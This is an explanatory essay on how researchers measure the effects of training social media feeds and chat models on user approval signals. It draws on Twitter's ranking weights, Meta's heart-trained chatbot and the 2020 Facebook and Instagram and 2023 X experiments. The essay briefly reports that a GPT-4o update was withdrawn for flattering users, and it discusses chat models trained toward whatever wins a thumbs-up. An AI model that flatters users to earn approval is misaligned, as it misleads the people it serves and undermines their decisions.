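# Measuring the society-wide effects of training AI on user approval signals

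## Approval signals and the effects to be measured

Social media feeds and AI chat models collect quick reactions from their users, such as likes, clicks, hearts and thumbs-up. An *approval signal* is a reaction of this kind that the system records and its operator trains or tunes the system to increase. Large platforms have ranked feeds on such signals for a decade or more, and some companies now train chat models on them too. Critics worry that the practice changes people's politics, moods and relationships for the worse. Researchers usually test this with randomized experiments, and how much they can learn depends on who gets which version of the system and which effects they measure.

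Companies routinely test a new chat model by giving it to a random slice of users and checking whether they press thumbs-up more often than users who still have the old one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns as what the company looks at in a small test before release. Users in one such test liked the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days because it flattered people. A company cannot tell from a higher thumbs-up rate whether users made better decisions that week, whether they treated other people differently, or what would happen if everybody had the new model. Attitudes, wellbeing, knowledge and behaviour towards others are *downstream outcomes*, which matter after and beyond the reaction itself and have to be measured separately.

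### How a feed turns reactions into a ranking

For each post that might appear in a feed, a model estimates the probability that this particular viewer will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and shows the posts in order of the total:

$$\text{score} = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_K p_K$$

In 2023, Twitter (now X) became the first major platform to publish the weights its ranking system gives to different kinds of engagement (Arvind Narayanan, *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Knight First Amendment Institute). A reply counted 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt the ranking system and ran it on tweets about the 2024 US election. The table below uses their average predictions for tweets linking to low-credibility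 sites (post A) and high-credibility sites (post B), treating each average as the prediction for a single post.

| Reaction | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.238 | 3.21 | 0.282 | 3.81 |
| Retweet | 1.0 | 0.323 | 0.32 | 0.303 | 0.30 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.24 | 0.466 | 0.23 |
| **Score** | | | **3.78** | | **4.34** |

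Post B ranks first only because of replies. On retweets and likes alone, post A would score higher, 0.57 to 0.54, and it would rank first if the reply weight fell below about 0.67. X has since cut that weight to 5.0, which would still leave post B ahead if the other two weights stayed the same. Engineers can check the predicted probabilities against what users go on to do, but the weights reflect the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth.

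Other platforms use the same template. LinkedIn combines the predicted chances that a member will linger on a post, like it, comment on it or share it, according to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026). *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), by Jonathan Stray, Ravi Iyer and their coauthors, notes that real formulas often have hundreds more terms than the textbook one. Some of those terms predict how a user would answer a survey question about the post.

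Instagram orders posts by weighted predictions of how the viewer will react, and measures of use help to set the weights. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, describe an automated search that adjusts the weights online to improve a few headline metrics, and the launches they report raised sessions and daily active users. They also found that Instagram's prediction of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often the viewer has liked things in the past, so a good part of the signal reflects the viewer's habits and has little to do with the post.

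### How a chat model learns from reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the hearts that people can leave on messages from its Meta AI chatbot. The team labelled each logged response 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they oversampled those that did, producing a million examples of which a tenth had one. They then trained a *reward model*, which scores a chat model's responses so that training can raise the score. This one estimates the probability of a heart from the response and up to ten turns of conversation.

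In the main training stage that follows, the chat model produces four candidate responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes responses like the best one more likely. A penalty limits how far the model can drift from where it started. Meta's engineers repeated this for about 10,000 steps.

Hearts were never the only target. The team gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts: 0, 0.1 and 0.3. As a simplification, the last version was trained towards

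$$0.7 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.3 \times \text{safety} + 0.3 \times \text{predicted heart}$$

which has the same shape as the feed formula. (In practice each reward had its own set of prompts, so the sum describes the whole training run better than it describes any single response.) When Meta assigned users at random to the three versions, the heart rate rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger. If the starting rate was the usual one in a thousand, 28% comes to about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages.

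AI developers vary widely in how much they rely on approval signals in training. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on trained annotators' preferences to train Meta's role-playing characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. To help choose training examples, they used the predicted chance that a user would give a thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

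Feeds and chat models differ in two ways that matter for any experiment. A feed can only promote posts that people have already published, whereas a chat model writes new text, and training can push it towards sentences that no person has written, fitted to one user at one moment. Chats are also private, so friends do not see them or join in, and outside researchers cannot collect them as they can public tweets. A chat affects third parties mostly through what the user later says and does.

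### Four things that a thumbs-up might mean

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister. The chatbot replies that the sister is selfish, and the woman presses thumbs-up. This reply is what she *reacts to*. In a survey she would say that she prefers honest advice, which is what she *says she wants*. Phoning her sister to apologise might be what is *good for her*, though she may not know this until a month later. What is *good for others* includes what is good for the sister, who did not rate the reply.

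Engagement and users' stated preferences differ measurably. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted their feed to reflect, and the resulting order of posts was uncorrelated with the platform's order.

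Chat users' ratings only partly reflect the qualities they say they value. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 people who first said how much seven qualities of an AI response mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses. Their ratings were associated at least as strongly with features the survey never mentioned, such as length and formatting, as with text measures of the seven qualities. But people who said they cared more about a quality tended to favour models that other participants saw as strong on it.

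Asking people what they want does not settle what is good for them either. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) distinguishes the choices people make among the options they notice from those they would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of users whose choices in the moment conflict with what they actually want, on a platform that observes only behaviour. In the model, some content changes that increase engagement make users happier and others make them less happy, and the platform cannot tell which from its data. The result proves only that this can happen, without establishing that it does on any real platform. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*,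 Stray makes the opposing case that someone who keeps coming back to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it.

Effects on others are the hardest of the four to find in a company's data. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that nearly every optimization loop uses per-user measures, and that companies look at effects on the wider population afterwards, if at all. Rewording the thumbs-up button would not fix this, because the affected person is often not a user.

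### From the signal to society

The feared harm depends on a series of steps. A company gives more weight to some user reaction, and the system shows or writes different content. That content changes what individuals believe, how they feel or how they behave. Their behaviour then affects other people, and with enough users it may change a society's politics or manners.

Evidence of an effect at one step does not establish an effect at the next. Milli and colleagues showed that Twitter's algorithm selected angrier tweets with more hostility towards the other political side, which is an effect on content. They also found that readers felt worse about that side straight after reading each tweet, which is an effect on individuals. Their study did not establish whether the feeling lasted until the evening or made readers ruder to other people. An effect can fade at every step, but it can also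 grow at the last one, from individuals to society. Iyer, who used to work at Meta, told Hendrix that publishers had complained that the company's incentives led them to put out material they were not proud of. Such a change also reaches people who read the same publishers but never open the app.

### What random assignment makes possible

Comparing people who react differently is a poor way to test any of these links. Han and colleagues found that new users had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week when hearts made up ten percentage points more of their first-day feedback measure. This may be because hearts reveal satisfaction. But it may also be because warm, sociable people tend both to leave hearts and to keep using chatbots, in which case increasing the number of hearts would not keep more users active.

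In an *A/B test*, a company randomly assigns users to one of two or more versions of a product. The groups should therefore differ at the start only by chance, even on traits that nobody recorded. Random assignment also lets researchers calculate how large those chance differences are likely to be. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance for reporting randomized trials in medicine, lists both among the main advantages of random assignment.

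Some people switch a setting back or stop using the product instead of staying with the version they were assigned. The *intention-to-treat effect* compares people by assigned version, whether or not they kept to it. *High prevalence of potential biases threatens the interpretation of trials* warns that moving or dropping participants reintroduces selection bias. Including people who did not keep to their version dilutes the measured effect. If 60% of a group keep a new feed, and it shifts their attitudes by 0.10 units while leaving the others unaffected, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.06. Company metrics sometimes quietly exclude part of the assigned group. Nie and colleagues' measure of "engagement depth" averages only over users who engaged at all, so a model that draws more casual users into one short chat could lower the average even if nobody chats less.

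Researchers usually report such effects in *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how much people differ on an outcome. If warmth towards the other party is scored from 0 to 100 with an SD of 25 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2.5 points. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these cut-offs arbitrary and gives the example of a reliable 0.1 SD fall in suicide rates, which is not trivial despite its size. Milli and colleagues measured a drop of 0.17 SD in feeling towards the other side.

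Every estimate is also somewhat off by chance. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated so that, if researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true effect. With 5,000 people in each of two groups, the interval extends roughly 0.04 SD either side of the estimate, so an estimate of 0.03 SD would have an interval from −0.01 to 0.07 SD. This is a *null result* because the interval includes zero. The researchers cannot rule out that there is no effect, but they also cannot rule out an effect as large as 0.07 SD.

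The experiment compares people who live in the same society at the same time. The *direct effect* is the difference between treated and untreated users while nearly everyone else's system stays the same. The *society-wide effect* is the difference between a world where everyone has the system and a world where no one does. The direct effect can be smaller or larger than the society-wide effect whenever one person's treatment affects somebody else. If a chatbot makes its users curter with colleagues, and the colleagues become curt in return, people in both groups end up worse off, but the experiment measures only the difference between the groups. If a chatbot improves job applications, it can clearly benefit the few applicants who have it but give applicants as a whole no benefit once they all have it.

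## What a null result shows: the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

People who doubt that feed ranking does political harm often cite experiments that Meta and outside academics ran around the November 2020 US presidential election. Volunteers used altered versions of Facebook or Instagram for weeks or months and answered surveys about politics before and after. Most of the alterations greatly changed what people saw, but almost none detectably changed their political attitudes. The samples were big enough for these null results to rule out many, but not all, of the effects that critics of feed ranking worry about.

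Meta's researchers started the project with two academics, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who brought in 15 more. Meta paid for the research. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not suppress a finding. Michael Wagner, a professor tasked with evaluating the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but objected that Meta had set the agenda, as Prithvi Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Participants were volunteers. In the reshares experiment described below, Meta advertised the study to 14.6 million Facebook users, and about 1.3% agreed to take part.

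### What the experiments changed

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing the effect of ranking itself. For three months, they gave some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while others kept Meta's ranked feed. The samples were about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). People with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average US monthly user, and people with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the change cut use by about a fifth.

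It also changed the mix of content. On Facebook, uncivil posts fell by 43% from a base of about 3% of what participants saw, as critics of ranking might have hoped. But posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 69% from a base of 2.6%, and political posts rose by 15% from a base of 13.5%.

In a second three-month experiment, Guess and his coauthors removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports the results, again from about 23,000 users. Political news fell by more than half as a share of the feed, content from untrustworthy sources fell by 31%, and use of Facebook fell by only about 5%.

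Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the idea of the echo chamber. From 24 September to 23 December, for half of the 23,377 participants, Facebook demoted posts from friends, Pages and groups that seemed to share the user's politics. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw (143 posts a day) and 36.2% of what the treated group saw (92 posts a day). Only some of the replacements came from the other political side, whose share rose from 20.7% to 27.9%. Time on Facebook did not change significantly. Treated users were more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, so a system trained on reactions might have learned to show more of them again.

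Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, went further and paid people to deactivate their accounts. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27% were offered $150 to deactivate for the six weeks before the election. The rest were offered $25 to deactivate for one week, so the groups differed for the other five. Over those five weeks, the share of people using the platform on a given day was about 83% lower in the six-week group. People who left Facebook spent roughly a quarter of the freed time on other social media and news apps.

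In the fifth experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) replaced some people's political ads with other ads for six weeks. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports the results, which cover 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. The change was small for most people. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week, but half of them saw about nine or fewer. Presidential campaigns mainly showed ads to their own supporters, and Allcott and colleagues classified 46% of the presidential ads on Facebook as requests for donations. Removing political ads had no clear effect on platform use, though people may have engaged slightly more with other political content.

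### What happened to attitudes and knowledge

*Affective polarization* is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. *Issue polarization* is the gap between the policy opinions of the two parties' supporters. The table gives the results for affective polarization and political knowledge in standard deviations. Entries that are single estimates have 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A minus sign means people with the altered version scored lower.

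| Change | Affective polarization | Political knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | No significant change | No significant change |
| No reshared posts | No significant change | Lower news knowledge within the sample |
| Fewer like-minded posts | Within ±0.03; effects beyond ±0.1 excluded | No measurable change in belief in false claims |
| Facebook deactivated | −0.031 (−0.062 to −0.000) | −0.033 (−0.069 to 0.003) |
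| Instagram deactivated | −0.030 (−0.064 to 0.003) | Close to zero (−0.028 to 0.050) |
| No political ads | Effects above 0.043 excluded | Effects above 0.043 excluded |

Issue polarization changed no more than affective polarization did. In the deactivation experiment, the intervals for both platforms exclude effects larger than 0.04 SD in either direction. In another experiment from the same project, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut exposure to sources that repeatedly publish misinformation by about 70% and found no measurable effect on attitudes, even among people who had seen a lot of it.

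The clearest exceptions are in news knowledge. People without reshared posts became worse at telling which events had happened in the past week, although it is less certain that this would hold for Facebook users in general. Guess's explanation is that reshares include more material from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so people who lose both end up less informed.

Deactivating Facebook had a similar effect. It lowered news knowledge by 0.098 SD, a little under a fifth of the gap between college graduates and everybody else. People who had left Facebook also seemed slightly better at rejecting false stories, by 0.042 SD, though this result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Allcott and colleagues averaged these two scores with a third, on knowledge of the candidates' policies, so the overall knowledge result in the table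 was close to zero. A null result on an index may therefore hide two real but opposite effects. The chronological feed could also have had opposite effects on attitudes that offset each other, since it reduced incivility and increased untrustworthy content.

Deactivation also reduced political participation, by 0.167 SD for Facebook and 0.090 SD for Instagram, mostly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. It improved people's emotional state by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram, though only the Facebook result was significant after correction. So five weeks off a platform was long enough to change some survey measures.

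### How small an effect could they have found?

An experiment's *power* is its chance of producing a significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers often plan for 80% power at the 5% significance level. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect for which the experiment has the planned power.

For a simple comparison the sum is short. Suppose each of two groups has $n$ people. In SD units, the standard error of the difference between them (the typical size of its chance error) is $\sqrt{2/n}$. An estimate counts as significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a true effect $d$ to produce such an estimate 80% of the time, it has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out:

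$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\text{and so}\quad n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD therefore requires about 1,600 people in each group. With groups of that size, the standard error is about 0.036 SD, and an estimate must exceed about 0.07 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.1 SD, four in five estimates will exceed that threshold. The required group size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting 0.03 SD requires about 17,400 people per group, and 0.02 SD about 39,000.

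Baseline surveys reduce the number of people needed. Most of the variation in people's feelings about the parties existed before the experiment, so researchers who measured those feelings beforehand can subtract the predictable part. If answers before and after have a correlation of $r$, the number of people needed is multiplied by $1-r^2$. With a correlation of 0.8, that factor is 0.36, and detecting an effect of 0.03 SD takes about 6,300 people per group.

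Nyhan and colleagues had about 11,700 people per group, which without baseline data would give a minimum detectable effect of 0.037 SD. They report a minimum of 0.019 SD for affective polarization. If they used the same conventions, their baseline measures must have accounted for nearly three-quarters of the variation in people's answers, which is plausible for something as settled as feelings about political parties. Stable attitudes are hard to shift, but a small shift in them is much easier to detect because earlier answers predict later ones well.

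The chronological and reshares experiments had Facebook samples of about the same size, so their minimum detectable effects were probably of the same order. An uneven split between treatment and control groups would raise them somewhat.

Power is mainly useful for planning. Once the results are in, the confidence intervals are a better guide to which effects remain possible, and they can be wider than the sample sizes suggest. Nyhan and colleagues say that they can rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on each of their eight main outcomes, which is about six times their minimum detectable effect of 0.019 for affective polarization. The gap is partly because 0.12 has to cover the least precise outcome, an index of vote choice and views of the candidates, for which the upper bound was 0.111. The 0.019 also applies only to the people in the sample. To estimate the effect on Facebook users in general,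 the team gave extra weight to the kinds of people who had volunteered least, and such weighting usually makes estimates less precise.

The deactivation experiment's estimates for affective polarization are small but not obviously zero. The Facebook estimate has a standard error of about 0.016 SD, so the minimum detectable effect was about 0.044 SD. If the true effect were the 0.031 SD that Allcott and colleagues estimated, an experiment of this size would produce a statistically significant result only about half the time.

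The Facebook estimate barely reached the conventional 0.05 threshold, with a p-value of 0.049. But the team had tested eight main outcomes and had committed in advance to a stricter threshold to limit chance findings, which the result did not meet. The Instagram estimate is almost identical. Averaging the two, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a reduction of about 0.031 SD, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.053. That average is weaker evidence than it looks because it singles out one of the eight outcomes after the results are known. Still, "a very small effect, if any" describes these two estimates better than "no effect".

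Whether 0.031 SD is small depends on the comparison. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978. The estimated effect of leaving Facebook is tiny compared with the total rise up to 2020, which was nearly 0.9 SD. But it amounts to reversing about a year and a half of growth in five weeks. The advertising experiment's limit of 0.043 SD equals about two years of growth.

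All these figures are averages over everyone in the experiment, so an effect of 0.02 SD could mean that everybody moved by 0.02 SD, or that one person in twenty moved by 0.4 SD and the rest did not move. Nyhan and colleagues looked for differences between subgroups, and none of their 272 planned estimates was significant after correction. But the minimum detectable effect for a subgroup with a tenth of the sample is about three times as large as for the whole sample, at 0.06 SD compared with 0.019 SD.

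### From "no detected effect" to "no harm"

Ravi Iyer and Juliana Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, complained that many people, and Facebook itself, were reading too much into the first results. The reading they had in mind is that the experiments detected no effect on polarization, and therefore feed algorithms do not polarize. To get from one to the other, a person has to accept all of the following:

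1. The experiments removed the feature of the feed that critics blame.
2. If that feature polarizes people, removing it for weeks or months makes them less polarized.
3. The surveys were precise enough to detect the change.
4. The researchers detected none.
5. What holds when a few people's feeds change also holds when everybody's do.

The researchers found no significant change in polarization, and the surveys were precise enough to detect a fairly small average change. The other three steps are harder to defend.

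Only the chronological feed removed ranking by predicted reactions while keeping people on the platform. Feeds with fewer like-minded posts or no reshares were still ranked, and people who deactivated their accounts lost ranked posts along with everything else on the platform. Even the chronological feed is a debatable comparison, because it brought in more untrustworthy content and because Meta's emergency measures around the election were changing what ordinary users saw at the same time.

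A large percentage change in exposure can also amount to only a few posts. Demoting like-minded sources cut each person's exposure to uncivil posts by only 1.24 views a day. Political posts made up 13.5% of what participants in the chronological experiment saw. If the share was similar in the like-minded experiment, and demotion affected political posts in the same way as others, treated users saw about 12 political posts a day from like-minded sources instead of 19. They also still watched television and talked to their families. In an interview with Matt Grossmann (2023), *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, Guess similarly said that even a very powerful intervention on one platform changes only a fraction of the information that people encounter.

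#### Can attitudes move in three months?

The critics' main objection, made by Iyer and Schroeder, is that surveys of stable attitudes generally do not respond to short-term product changes, whatever the product. They cite an internal Facebook study, with a larger sample than these experiments, in which big changes to the algorithm had no detectable effect on users' wellbeing or sense of meaning. Facebook's researchers concluded that such general questions were probably the wrong measure and suggested asking people about specific experiences instead. On this view, we can learn little about the feed from a null result for affective polarization, because nearly any change to a feed would have produced one.

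The choice of question matters. Milli and colleagues found their effect by asking people right after each tweet, whereas Guess and his coauthors asked about the parties in general, weeks into the experiment.

But these survey measures can move. In an earlier deactivation experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, leaving Facebook reduced issue polarization by a statistically significant 0.10 SD. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the effect may have been absent in 2020 because people get so much political content from other sources during a presidential campaign, or because the two surveys asked about different issues. In the two weeks after the 2020 election, the same surveys recorded a substantial drop in Republicans' belief in the legitimacy of the process and a rise in Democrats', though a lost election is a much bigger shock than a rearranged feed. In *Reranking partisan animosity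 in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), a ten-day experiment on X changed feelings towards the other party by about two points out of 100.

A stronger version of the objection is that removing a cause need not undo its effects. Facebook opened in 2004, and many participants had used it for a decade or more before anyone altered their feeds. If ranking had made them more hostile in, say, 2014, three months of different posts might not make them friendlier again. Nyhan and colleagues, who for ethical reasons only reduced exposure to like-minded sources, acknowledge that increasing it might worsen polarization more than reducing it helps. They found no sign that the effect varied with how long people had been on Facebook. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because almost nobody in the United States in 2020 was new to social media.

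The step from individuals to society is the weakest of the five. Participants' friends, politicians and newspapers were still posting to ranked feeds, so the experiments could not change what they chose to post. Milli and colleagues make this point about the chronological experiment. It is also central to Iyer and Schroeder's argument, because they think the largest harm may come from publishers and politicians who learn that divisive material gets attention.

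#### What the nulls do exclude

The researchers' conclusions were more limited than those in the headlines. Stroud and Tucker said that changing the algorithm for a few months was unlikely to change people's political attitudes, but that they did not know why. They suggested that the experiments may have been too short, that the platforms may have been around too long already, or that people may have too many other sources of information. Jennifer Pan, who helped lead the experiment with chronological feeds, concluded only that such a feed was "no silver bullet" for polarization. Allcott and colleagues wrote that if access to Facebook contributes to polarization, the effect is either small or takes longer than five weeks to accumulate.

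These conclusions are narrow, but they are some evidence against a view many people held before 2020, that the feed affects its users quickly and strongly. At the average rate since 1978, affective polarization would have risen by about 0.34 SD between Facebook's opening and the 2020 election. If a fifth of that rise came from people's own current use of Facebook and would disappear within five weeks of leaving, deactivation would have reduced affective polarization by about 0.067 SD, which is just outside the published interval. If the share were a tenth, the reduction would be 0.034 SD, which fits the data very well. The experiment is therefore evidence that personal, quickly reversible effects did not cause a large share of the rise, though they could have caused a modest share.

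In a review of research on online misinformation, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues call it a misperception that social media is a primary cause of problems such as polarization. They stress that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated in a narrow fringe who seek it out. The 2020 results fit this view, at least for the average user over one autumn. They are less informative about the fringe, because an experiment on volunteers includes few of these people.

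The experiments were also too small to detect very small effects. A simple comparison would need 157,000 people per group to detect an effect of 0.01 SD, and adjusting for baseline measures as good as those of Nyhan and colleagues would reduce this only to about 42,000. An effect of that size would be trivial if it faded within a few months, but if the same effect were added every three months for ten years, the total would be 0.4 SD, more than the whole rise in affective polarization over Facebook's first sixteen years.

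## What the treated users are compared with

An experiment measures the difference between a treated and an untreated condition, so its result depends on both. In the 2020 chronological-feed experiment, Guess and colleagues compared people who had just lost Meta's ranking with people who still had it. Most participants had already spent years on ranked feeds, and Meta changed the ranked feed while the experiment was running. Either problem could make ranking look less harmful than it is.

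### Users whom the feed has already changed

When the 2020 results came out, Frances Haugen objected to the experiment's timing in an interview carried by Stars and Stripes. Haugen is a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of internal documents to US regulators in 2021. She argued that by autumn 2020 thousands of users had already joined huge groups that would flood their feeds with potentially problematic posts. If Facebook had recommended such a group to someone in 2018, turning off ranking in 2020 would not have removed them from it. Their chronological feed would therefore be a poor guide to what they would have seen if Facebook had never ranked or recommended anything. Joshua Tucker accepted the general point, saying the finding could not show what the world would have been like without social media over the previous 10 to 15 years.

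A little notation makes the problem easier to see. Write $Y(\text{past}, \text{present})$ for a person's attitude, where each entry is "on" or "off" depending on whether they had the ranked feed in that period. Then

$$\underbrace{Y(\text{on},\text{on}) - Y(\text{off},\text{off})}_{\text{whole effect}} = \underbrace{Y(\text{on},\text{on}) - Y(\text{on},\text{off})}_{\text{part that fades}} + \underbrace{Y(\text{on},\text{off}) - Y(\text{off},\text{off})}_{\text{part that persists}}$$

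An experiment that switches ranking off measures only the part of ranking's effect that fades before the final survey, but critics of ranking worry about the whole effect. Suppose years of ranking have shifted people's attitudes by 0.12 SD, and nine-tenths of that shift would survive three months without it. The effect left to measure would then be 0.012 SD, which is smaller than even the 0.019 SD that Nyhan and colleagues could detect.

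To measure the whole effect, researchers need people who do not already have the system. Facebook had few such people in 2020, but X had a fair number in 2023 because it let users choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following").

### Switching X's algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run two experiments at once, without X's cooperation. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and paid them $2.50 to stick to it and return for the second survey. In total, 4,965 people completed the study. Of the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, 580 were assigned to switch to the algorithmic feed and 626 to stay. Of the 3,759 who had been using the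 algorithmic feed, which was the default, 1,841 were assigned to switch to the chronological feed and 1,918 to stay. About 85% said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organizations supplied 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 27% in the chronological feed, while political activists supplied 27% and 22% respectively. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological feed. The share of liberal posts differed less, at 33.0% and 32.0%.

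The table shows the effects of each switch in standard deviations, with p-values in brackets. For political attitudes, a positive number means a conservative shift (or, on Ukraine, a shift towards the Kremlin's position).

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 (0.016) | 0.035 (0.150) |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | 0.083 (0.026) | −0.000 (0.992) |
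| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.123 (0.007) | 0.007 (0.773) |
| All attitudes on policy and current news | 0.124 (0.004) | 0.017 (0.453) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 (0.824) | 0.002 (0.883) |
| Engagement with X | 0.140 (0.014) | −0.055 (0.081) |
| Low wellbeing | 0.033 (0.344) | 0.010 (0.632) |

People who switched to the algorithm gave higher priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also more likely to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable (25.2% compared with 19.6%) and to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively (40.9% compared with 33.4%). Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. Guess and colleagues also found no significant effects on the attitudes they measured on Facebook and Instagram.

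The null results on partisanship and affective polarization are fairly precise. The p-values imply that both 95% confidence intervals lie within about 0.04 SD of zero. If Gauthier and colleagues had asked only about the parties, they would have reported that switching on X's algorithm had no effect on people's politics. They suggest that feelings about the parties are more rigid than views on current events, as Iyer and Schroeder would also expect.

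The shifts seem to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly moving, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. If the pattern is real, the algorithm may have increased issue polarization by moving Republicans further from Democrats on policy, even though affective polarization stayed the same.

The experiment does not test approval signals directly. The algorithmic feed added posts from accounts that people did not follow, as well as reordering the rest, and the team could not see why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. In an interview for T-invariant's *Social Networks* (2026), Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, a co-author, said the study could not distinguish deliberate intervention by X's owner from ranking that favours whatever holds people's attention. She saw some indirect evidence for the second explanation, because the algorithm also promoted left-wing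 activists but users did not start following them. Commenting on the results in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi also thought the changes in attitude could be a by-product of ranking for engagement.

### Do the two effects really differ?

A significant estimate and an insignificant one may not differ significantly from each other, so significant results on one side of the table and none on the other are not enough to show that the algorithm's effects are hard to reverse.

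Engagement is a good example. If switching the algorithm off exactly reversed the effect of switching it on, the two true effects would add up to zero. The estimates add up to 0.085 SD. Working back from the p-values, their standard errors are about 0.057 and 0.032, and since the two groups contain different people, the standard error of the sum is

$$\sqrt{0.057^2 + 0.032^2} \approx 0.065$$

The sum is 1.3 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.19), so there is no good evidence that engagement responds differently to the two switches, even though only one of the estimates is significant.

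The political attitudes pass the same test. For the index of all attitudes, the sum is 0.141 SD with a standard error of about 0.049, or 2.9 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.004). Policy priorities (p ≈ 0.005) and Ukraine (p ≈ 0.01) also pass separately. These are rough calculations from the rounded figures in the main paper, and Gauthier and colleagues include formal tests of the same hypothesis in their supplement. Unequal sample sizes probably don't explain the result either, because the group that switched the algorithm off was three times as large, so a true effect of 0.12 SD should have been easier to find there.

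The 95% interval for the effect of switching off runs from about −0.03 to 0.06 SD, which is narrow enough to be informative. If the algorithm had originally moved its long-term users by 0.124 SD, less than a quarter of that shift could have faded in seven weeks.

The size of the effect of switching on is much less certain. With a standard error of about 0.043 SD, the minimum detectable effect was about 0.12 SD, almost exactly the effect the team found. If the true effect were 0.06 SD, fewer than a third of experiments of this size would produce a significant result, and the significant estimates would all be at least 0.084 SD. The published estimate could therefore be too high by chance, in which case the true asymmetry is smaller too.

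#### The people who had chosen the chronological feed

I would trust each of the two comparisons more than the comparison between them.

 

Random assignment makes the groups within each experiment alike, but it did not determine who started on which feed. The people who started on the chronological feed had actively chosen it. They were slightly older than the others and more likely to have a college education (63% compared with 56%) and to use X for hard news (73% compared with 68%).

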